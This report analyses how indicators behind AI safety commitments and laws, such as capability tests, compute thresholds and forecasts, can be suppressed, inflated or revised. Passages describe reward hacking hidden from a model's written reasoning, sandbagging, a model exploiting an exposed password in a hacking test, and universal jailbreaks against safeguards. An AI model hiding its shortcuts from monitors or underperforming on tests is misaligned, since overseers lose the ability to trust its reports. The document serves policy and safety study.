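# Manipulating the indicators that trigger AI safety and policy commitments

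## Commitments that take effect when an indicator crosses a line

Some promises and laws about artificial intelligence (AI) require a stated action only once a quantity crosses a threshold. For example, a company promises to tighten its security once tests show that its AI model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The European Union places extra duties on a model's developer once training has used more than a certain amount of computation. Such a rule is called a trigger, and the quantity it depends on is called an indicator.

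The action nearly always burdens someone, for example by delaying a product or requiring expensive security, so someone has a reason to manipulate the indicator instead of reducing the danger. Manipulation means acting on an indicator to change whether the trigger fires, without changing the risk that the indicator represents. Suppression pushes the indicator away from the threshold to keep the trigger from firing, and inflation pushes it towards the threshold to make the trigger fire.

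### If-then commitments

Among AI developers, the usual form is the if-then commitment, a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. Companies began publishing such promises in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment and credited the name to an earlier paper by others.

In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the line if its advice could give someone a better than one-in-ten chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. That person would have a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and it must store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists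 would be very unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

The experiment that would settle whether a model has this capability would give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from another, and see who builds the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. These range from laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen down to written questions about biology, which were the common choice when the Carnegie Endowment published the primer. The commitment is about the capability, but results on a substitute trigger it, and those results can change when the capability hasn't.

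Three months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed criteria for choosing the capabilities. Until then, companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. Each capability should be connected to a plausible threat, require safeguards that are hard to build, and pose a risk of very large damage (a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial one of more than $100 billion). It should also be specific enough to guide the design of demanding tests, and be something that might emerge fairly soon. The criteria do not include resistance to manipulation, because Karnofsky deliberately left enforcement and accountability for others to work out.

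### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger has an indicator, someone who measures it, a threshold, someone who declares the threshold crossed, and a required action. Someone could interfere with any of these parts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided a real example in November 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. One of the RSP's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research.

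Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the rate at which the overall capabilities of AI models improve as an indicator. The threshold is double both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold, and a doubled year brings 9 × 9, or 81 times. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. Alternatively, a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet the threshold.

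Anthropic does the measuring, using its own data, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the result. METR takes no payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it depended on the company for internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below the threshold, which is a factor of 2. By METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied 1.97, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. That is so close to 2 that a small change in the assumed baseline decides whether the threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it, although most of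 the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic also makes the declaration. It made one on November 10, in a securities filing ahead of its stock market flotation, and based it on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the technical report on its newest model had said that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect", and in this case the trigger was Anthropic's own forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts for future models, so outsiders cannot check them.

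For the required action, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development with AI systems searching the logs for threats, systematic checks for misaligned behaviour, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed reports on all of this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that at this threshold the company commits only to pursuing the goals in its safety roadmap, which it says are not hard commitments.

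Companies also act without a trigger. On November 30, Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The decision depends on the company's judgement, so there is no indicator to manipulate and no threshold to hold the company to.

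### What depends on which indicator

Legislators have mostly preferred quantities that an accountant or an engineer could count. The EU's AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to develop it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

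California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. Developers past both thresholds must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each model, while those past only the compute threshold need only provide high-level transparency, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The statute, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody can measure that risk directly from a model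 before the harm occurs, so the law uses compute and revenue instead.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Three major proposals in Congress would have the federal government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

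| Source of the trigger | Indicator and threshold | What follows | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | Weapons-related and other dangerous capabilities; doubled pace of AI progress | Safeguards, security work, risk reports | Voluntary |
| Other developers' frameworks | Capability thresholds that each developer sets | Safeguards that each developer chooses | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | In force |
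| California SB 53 | Compute above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Published framework and transparency reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Published framework, incident reports | Enacted, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Status as a large frontier developer | Duties similar to New York's, audits from 2028 | Enacted, effective January 2027 |
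| Bills in the US Congress | Results of government evaluations | Power to block dangerous models | Proposed |
| Public forecasts, prediction market prices, share prices | A probability or price past a set value | Varies with the proposal | Proposed |

The voluntary and legal rows are related. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, and these frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Voluntary commitments may continue to shape legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for future American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A legal speed limit would need an agreed measure of speed, and Anthropic and METR have just shown how hard it is to get such a measure to within a few percent.

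The table lists forecasts and market prices as proposals. A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens, so its prices work as probabilities, and a rule could in principle use them as it uses a compute count. The economist Jason Abaluck, for example, has proposed a trigger based on forecasts. These proposals differ from the Anthropic case in who does the forecasting, since Anthropic predicted its own progress, largely in private.

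### Why anyone fixes the line in advance

One reason for a government or company to commit in advance, rather than wait and decide when the time comes, is that it makes agreement easier. The Carnegie Endowment primer observes that people who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who expect them never cannot agree on what to do today, but they can sign the same if-then commitment. The first group expects safeguards soon, while the second expects to pay for some tests and little else. Another reason is that, before the threshold is crossed, there is no finished product losing money each week it is held back.

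Setting the line in advance also helps developers prepare, since strong security for model weights can take years to build. Anthropic said that its early commitments forced several of its safety and security teams to hire much faster than they otherwise would have.

A public threshold also makes delay harder to excuse. Once the capability arrives, a developer that has already named it and the safeguard it requires cannot easily claim that the question needs more study. Williams and Freund argue that under the old version of Anthropic's policy, which implied a pause if safeguards were not ready, releasing a model anyway would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators.

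An if-then commitment only works if the company still keeps it when doing so becomes difficult. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described Anthropic's old policy as a binary trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing competitors who had made no such promise. Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy. The 2024 primer had warned that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. It also acknowledged that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

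### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

An indicator tends to get worse once something depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed this in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had found a stable statistical relation between interest rates and the public's demand for money, but it broke down after they tried to use it to steer the money supply. Goodhart's law, in its original sense, is that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

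The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a more pessimistic version of this idea in the 1970s, from evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. Training compute predicts capability well enough while developers have no legal reason to limit it, and may predict it less well once they have one. Under Campbell's law, using an indicator to make decisions can also damage the process it is meant to monitor. If a developer's testing team learns that a high score on a weapons test means months of delay, the company may lose both an honest score and the team's habit of looking hard for dangerous capabilities.

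Both laws describe a tendency, unlike the laws of physics, and don't specify how large the distortion will be or how soon it will come. With a trigger, the pressure should also be strongest near the threshold. A developer whose model is just over a compute threshold might gain a great deal by lowering the count, while one whose model used a hundredth of that compute would gain nothing. Such behaviour usually shows up in data as bunching, an unusual pile-up of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold.

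### Error and old age

An indicator can mislead through honest error as well as manipulation. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's best performance, including taking several answers and keeping the best, and having the model reason step by step before answering. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker than it is, which is also what someone trying to suppress the score would want. But the company reported the lapse itself and judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, so it was probably an honest error.

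Errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as when it has memorised answers from its training data. A pattern of errors that mostly understate capability is weaker evidence of manipulation than it may seem. Honest mistakes might be expected to fall in both directions, but careless testing also tends to understate capability, because testers who make little effort miss what the model can do.

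An indicator can also become outdated when technology changes what a given reading means. Lawmakers expected this to happen with compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Act "initially" sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission can amend it. According to the National Law Review, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

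When the party bound by a threshold can also revise it, it is hard to tell whether a revision is meant to fix an outdated threshold or to avoid triggering it. In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, the lower of which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model did not cross the lower level, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced both levels with a single, higher one. This removed a requirement that, once a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A company trying to avoid that requirement would have made the same change. One piece of evidence against that motive is that Anthropic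 had published a report on the model's sabotage risk on February 10, without waiting for the threshold to require one.

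## Who gains from moving an indicator, and when it pays

Anthropic measured its own progress, set the threshold and later moved it, and would have borne the burden of crossing it. Few parties have both that much access and that much at stake, but many others gain or lose when a trigger fires. Most of them, including developers, can have reasons to want either a high or a low reading.

### Interested parties

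A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities lets a developer avoid delay and expensive security, while a high score on a test of general ability helps it sell the product. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation* that the leaderboard results that bring a developer market position and investment also bring regulatory attention.

Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as a leader on common benchmarks but had not published the safety report it had promised. Google replied that it had tested the model before release. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model" because the company's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. According to Fortune, OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than its earlier GPT-4o. Both statements could be true without OpenAI altering any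 score, because it compared the model with stronger ones to explain the missing report and with a weaker one to sell it.

In a more recent case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a widely followed index in September 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point above GPT-6.1 Sol. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), this returned Google to the top three labs. Google soon defended the model's performance against claims that it struggled in real-world use (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was not significantly accelerating AI research and development from end to end.

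Those claims concern different quantities and can all be accurate. Still, a more able model will tend to score higher on both kinds of test, so a developer that wants the scores to diverge has to run the tests differently, which outsiders can look for. If a company allows a model many attempts and long reasoning when it measures coding skill, but a single quick attempt when it measures knowledge of weapons, a low score on the weapons test is weak evidence that the model lacks that knowledge.

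Other parties have mixed interests as well:

| Party | Gains from a low reading if | Gains from a high reading if |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It avoids delay and the cost of safeguards | It attracts customers and investors |
| Rival developers | The same threshold would bind them too | A competitor has to delay its model |
| Investors and traders | They own shares in the developer | They have bet that the trigger will fire |
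| Campaigners | They oppose restrictions | They want restrictions |
| Governments | They want a domestic company to keep its lead | They want grounds to regulate |
| Officials who would rather not act | The trigger would force a costly decision on them | Rarely |
| Evaluators paid by developers | The client wants to avoid a trigger | The client wants to advertise |

Most of these people can't interfere with a developer's internal tests, but a rival or a campaigner can publish an alarming demonstration of the developer's model, and a trader can buy contracts in a prediction market. Such interference sometimes makes the indicator more accurate. If a developer tested its model carelessly and a rival gets a dangerous answer out of it, the rival has found a real capability, even though its motive is selfish.

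Governments can have conflicting aims for the same developer. New York enacted its law despite a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, the privacy association IAPP reported. Officials in the two governments might hope for opposite results from the same test.

An official who prefers not to act has an easier task than a developer, because the official can avoid acting without changing the indicator, by ordering another study or treating an ambiguous result as negative. The developer will complain loudly if the official restricts a model that turns out to be harmless, but doing nothing about a dangerous model may have no visible consequence for years.

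Unlike METR, an evaluator that depends on developers' fees risks losing its next contract if it reports an unwelcome result. The evaluator also often chooses which tests to run, and Truong and colleagues cite earlier work that models an evaluator making this choice in its own interest.

### When suppressing a score pays

Suppose a model's true score lies d points past a threshold, and the developer can hide each point at a cost of c. The trigger would cost the developer L. Investigators detect the manipulation with probability q, in which case the developer pays a penalty F. On average, then, hiding the score costs cd plus qF, and it pays when

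L > cd + qF.

Rearranging this gives d < (L − qF)/c. A developer whose model scores within this distance of the threshold (the "tempted zone") has a financial reason to suppress the score.

In an invented example, L is $200 million, c is $10 million per point and q is 0.2. With a penalty of $500 million, the expected penalty is $100 million and the tempted zone is (200 − 100)/10 = 10 points. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is $200,000 and the zone is 19.98 points, almost the same as the 20 points with no penalty.

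The $1 million penalty in the example is the most that New York's attorney general can seek for a first violation under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), which allows up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, among other violations, according to the fuller text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. It might therefore apply to a developer that suppressed the score on a test its framework required. Legislators had originally set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $10 million penalty would have made little difference in the example, since it leaves a zone of 19.8 points.

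Better detection would not make so small a penalty an effective deterrent, since a $1 million fine would leave a zone of 19.9 points even if investigators caught every case. Closing the zone at q = 0.2 would require a penalty of $1 billion, equal to the maximum New York fines for one first violation and 333 later ones.

Making the developer carry out the required action after all would shrink the zone much more, to about 16 points, because detection would then cost it L plus the fine, or $201 million. This assumes that the action costs as much when it comes late. But if the trigger was supposed to delay a release and the product has already been on sale for a year, the developer has kept most of what it gained.

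The temptation also depends on the whole burden arriving at once. Suppose the burden instead rises evenly from nothing at the threshold to $200 million at 40 points past it. Hiding one point would then save a developer $5 million but cost $10 million, so suppression loses money at every distance, even with no penalty. This is the basic argument for graduated responses. It holds only if the burden is spread over more than L/c points, which is 20 in this example. If hiding a point cost only $2 million, the spread would have to exceed 100 points, and a 40-point slope would leave suppression profitable.

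### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study such problems under the name strategic classification, the theory of rules that people game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models them as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change, at a cost, the features that Jury will look at. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. This is the inequality above with L = 2 and no penalty.

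Their opening example is a school that admits children based on how many books are in their parents' home. Studies have found that this number predicts success at school, but once parents know about the rule, they can fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads.

Jury moves first and can allow for the response. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), a pass mark of 50 separates the qualified from the unqualified perfectly until people start inflating their scores. Raising the mark to 52 restores perfect accuracy, because reaching it would take the unqualified more effort than passing is worth to them. However, qualified people with scores just above 50 now have to make an extra effort to pass.

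The equivalent for a safety trigger is to set the threshold about 20 points below the dangerous level. Developers of dangerous models could then no longer afford to escape the trigger. Developers of harmless models that score within those 20 points still could, at a cost of up to $200 million each. The trigger would sort models correctly only if all of these developers cheated, and an honest one with a harmless model in that range would bear the full burden of the commitment. The designer would also need to know c, which probably differs between companies.

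An indicator is better if it is expensive to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested a classifier that accounts for the costs of gaming it, using spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They set those costs to roughly reflect the revenue a spammer would lose. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by removing a link to malware, but the message then no longer serves its purpose. The classifier did better than a standard one even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were rough.

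By the same logic, developers will seldom make a model worse for everyone to avoid a trigger, because customers would notice. Making it look worse only in a safety test doesn't affect the product, so the cost per point may be close to zero, far below the $10 million in the example.

Hardt and colleagues object to keeping the rule secret on the grounds that secrets leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. People also try to game rules they can't see. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of loan applicants who open or close credit cards to improve their credit scores.

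Truong and colleagues propose drawing test tasks at random from a private pool. Developers who can't predict the tasks gain little from narrow preparation, so their best response is to make the model good at everything they think might come up. This counters score inflation but does much less against suppression, because a developer that wants a low score can put little effort into the whole test without knowing any of the questions.

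Developers can also lower the reading honestly by making the model less dangerous. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) summarises the field's main result, which is that people take the easiest action that meets the threshold. If faking is easier than real improvement, people who are assessed only once have no reason to improve.

Repeated tests can change this, because some real improvement carries over from one test to the next. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a person will never choose improvement if (1 − βγ) times its cost exceeds the cost of faking, where β is how much the person values next period's reward relative to this period's and γ is the fraction of the improvement that survives until then. Suppose real improvement costs $25 million per point and faking costs $10 million. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, the long-run cost of improvement is 0.28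 × $25 million = $7 million per point, so a well-designed sequence of tests could encourage it. If only a fifth of the improvement survived, the long-run cost would be $20.5 million per point, and no sequence of tests could encourage it.

For an AI developer, γ depends on how much safety work carries over to the next model. A method for removing dangerous material from training data can be reused, while a suppressed score helps with only one test. A company that expects to be overtaken or sold within a year has a low β, so it is still better off faking.

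### How far a forecaster will shade a probability

Forecasters are usually rewarded for accuracy through a penalty on their squared error. Under that rule, the penalty per point grows with the size of the distortion, so a forecaster whose prediction feeds a trigger loses very little by distorting it slightly.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. If the event happens the error is 1 − r, and if it doesn't the error is r. With a charge of s times the squared error, the expected charge is

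s[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = s(r − p)² + sp(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so a forecaster who cares only about the charge does best by reporting r = p. Now suppose the forecaster also gains b for each unit of stated probability, perhaps because a campaign group or an employer prefers a high number. The forecaster then chooses r to maximise br − s(r − p)². Setting the derivative b − 2s(r − p) to zero gives

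r = p + b/(2s).

With s = $1,000 and b = $200, the most profitable report is 0.1 too high, so someone who believes the probability is 30% reports 40%. The exaggeration brings in $20 and adds $10 to the expected charge, for a net gain of $10. The first 0.01 of exaggeration brings in $2 and adds ten cents to the expected charge.

Any outside interest therefore biases the report at least slightly, unless the report is already at 0 or 1. Raising the stakes for accuracy shrinks the bias but doesn't remove it. With s = $10,000, the shift is 0.01. A reader who knew b and s could subtract the bias, but forecasters might not disclose the shares they own or the outcome they hope for.

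The calculation changes again if the forecaster receives a lump sum B once the stated probability reaches a threshold. Stating the threshold probability then pays whenever B exceeds s times the square of the gap between the threshold and the forecaster's actual belief. At s = $1,000, a $40 payment makes it profitable to close any gap smaller than 0.2. The forecaster has no reason to go past the threshold, so a cluster of forecasts exactly on it would be a warning sign of manipulation.

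### Reputation, staff and self-deception

These calculations assume someone who weighs the gains and drawbacks of manipulation precisely and cares about nothing else. This assumption is standard in strategic classification, although *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to replace it with more realistic behaviour. Companies also differ from individuals in ways that can make manipulation harder or easier.

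If a developer were caught suppressing a score, people would lose trust in everything else it reports. That loss belongs in F, and for a large company it could easily exceed New York's $1 million. Reputation can also encourage manipulation. If the public believes that every company suppresses its scores, an honest developer with a high reading looks more dangerous than its competitors and gets little credit for candour.

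Manipulation usually also needs the cooperation of the staff who run the tests, write the report and sign it, any of whom might refuse or tell an outsider. If ten people know and each independently has a 5% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That would double q from 0.2 to 0.4, which would eliminate the tempted zone under the $500 million penalty but hardly matter under the $1 million penalty.

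This protection doesn't work against self-deception. A team that hopes for a low score may stop looking for better prompts a little early, or accept a result from a faulty test because it seems plausible. If team members believe that each decision was reasonable, nobody has a lie to expose and investigators may find nothing wrong. Both c and q are then close to zero, and the inequality holds at almost any distance from the threshold. Careless testing by sincere people may therefore be a bigger problem than deliberate fraud, though it would be very hard to measure.

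### A penalty that Google applied by accident

An indicator can also lose its meaning when nobody wants it to. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade in training without doing the task as intended.

In October 2026 Google disclosed that a training penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning. During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the error as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

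The shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report in which features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

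In a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic and warns that training against visible reward hacking may leave developers with reward hacking they can't see.

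## Capability thresholds that developers judge for themselves

Developers' own frameworks require them to judge, for example, whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, which is harder than measuring how often it mentions a shortcut. The assessment takes several steps, and the developer controls nearly all of them.

### From threat model to sign-off

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first writes a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It uses the threat model to set two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger considerably worse, and OpenAI won't release it without safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold creates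 a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI then runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have the capability. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. It weighs all the available evidence, so no score is decisive by itself. If the model is over the threshold, the group reviews a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. Outsiders test the model when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

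Who does this work at OpenAI is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains.

A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold can manipulate the tests, interpret the written threshold in its own favor, or rewrite the threshold.

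### Testing with too little effort

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out what it can do. Testing with too little effort, called under-elicitation, makes a model look safer than it is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to avoid under-elicitation as a feature that developers' frameworks share.

The number of attempts is the simplest example. A model that succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten scores 10% if it gets a single attempt, but has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model released in February, uses both measures. In the Cyber Range, where the model has to break into simulated networks, it passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether the model can find and exploit flaws in web applications,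 OpenAI measures the success rate of single attempts because it wants to know how consistent the model is. Either choice is defensible, but a company that chose after seeing the results could decide whether the model passed.

Refusals also affect the score. Models that have learned to decline dangerous questions may decline them in tests too. One OpenAI model declined 30% of the questions on a test of laboratory know-how. If it had answered 80% of the rest correctly, its score would have been 56% with refusals counted as failures and 86% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is the cautious choice because a malicious user might find a way around the refusals.

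The software around a model also affects its scores. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and made it continue when it gave up. The model solved 86% of the challenges on attacking networks, 72% of those on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% of those on evading detection. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which Irregular ran through its own software instead of OpenAI's, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although OpenAI considered the newer model its most capable model at hacking so far. Irregular's software may have helped the older model, or the challenges may not measure whatever had improved.

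Faults in a test can raise a score, too. In two Cyber Range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key or password that a logging system had exposed, and used it to finish the task in a way OpenAI hadn't intended. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model solved one scenario properly and failed the other. A model may also underperform on tests of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging.

Testers can't rule out that a better method would have got more out of a model, so OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A low score may mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers stopped too soon. An employee of the developer decides how much testing is enough, and the company may badly want the testing already done to be judged sufficient.

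### Pressure to declare a model safe

Karnofsky gave an unusually direct account of such pressure in February 2026, after leading the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. The next thresholds in the old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development or nearly doing so, perhaps for years.

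Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done the public little good. He described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the capabilities in question and that safeguards were on course to be strong enough, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

This admission is evidence of a motive for manipulation, not of manipulation itself. It is fairly credible, because employees seldom volunteer that their company's risk assessments were under pressure. But that pressure was also one of Karnofsky's main arguments for the new policy, so making the admission also helped his case. And people who have worked under that kind of pressure may be poor judges of whether it affected them.

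### Acting without proof

Developers have also applied safeguards before they knew that a model was dangerous enough to need them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters on what the model will discuss and tighter security for its weights. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model would give little help to novices seeking chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky.

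OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex. It studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required the ability to discover advanced exploits, automate an attack end to end, and operate consistently. It paired each skill with a test, and treated success on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards.

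On some measures, this model was only slightly ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had kept below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges. The gap was wider on the Cyber Range, where the older model passed 8 of 15 scenarios and the newer one passed 12.

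Anthropic and OpenAI could truthfully have said that the evidence was inconclusive and treated their models as below the threshold. They did the opposite, which is evidence against the idea that companies suppress whatever they can. However, neither decision kept a model off the market. Karnofsky's account is about thresholds that would have stopped the company's work, and a company's willingness to accept filters and monitoring is only weak evidence that it would accept a pause.

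OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get past a model's protections, and found six complete ones for the system meant to block dangerous cyber requests. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute built another, which worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided these results should not delay the release, because jailbreaks would still take effort to find and because it expected to detect users who succeeded and fix the flaws quickly.

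### What "in conjunction with" means

Days after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the accusation concerned safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. OpenAI's framework requires such safeguards for a model with a High cybersecurity rating if the company uses it internally on a large scale. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

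OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a High cybersecurity rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. That phrase appears in the relevant table of the framework, in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said that the documents didn't look ambiguous.

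The literal text supports Calvin, but at least one outside reader was unsure of the requirement before the dispute. AI Lab Watch's summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had qualified it with "probably".

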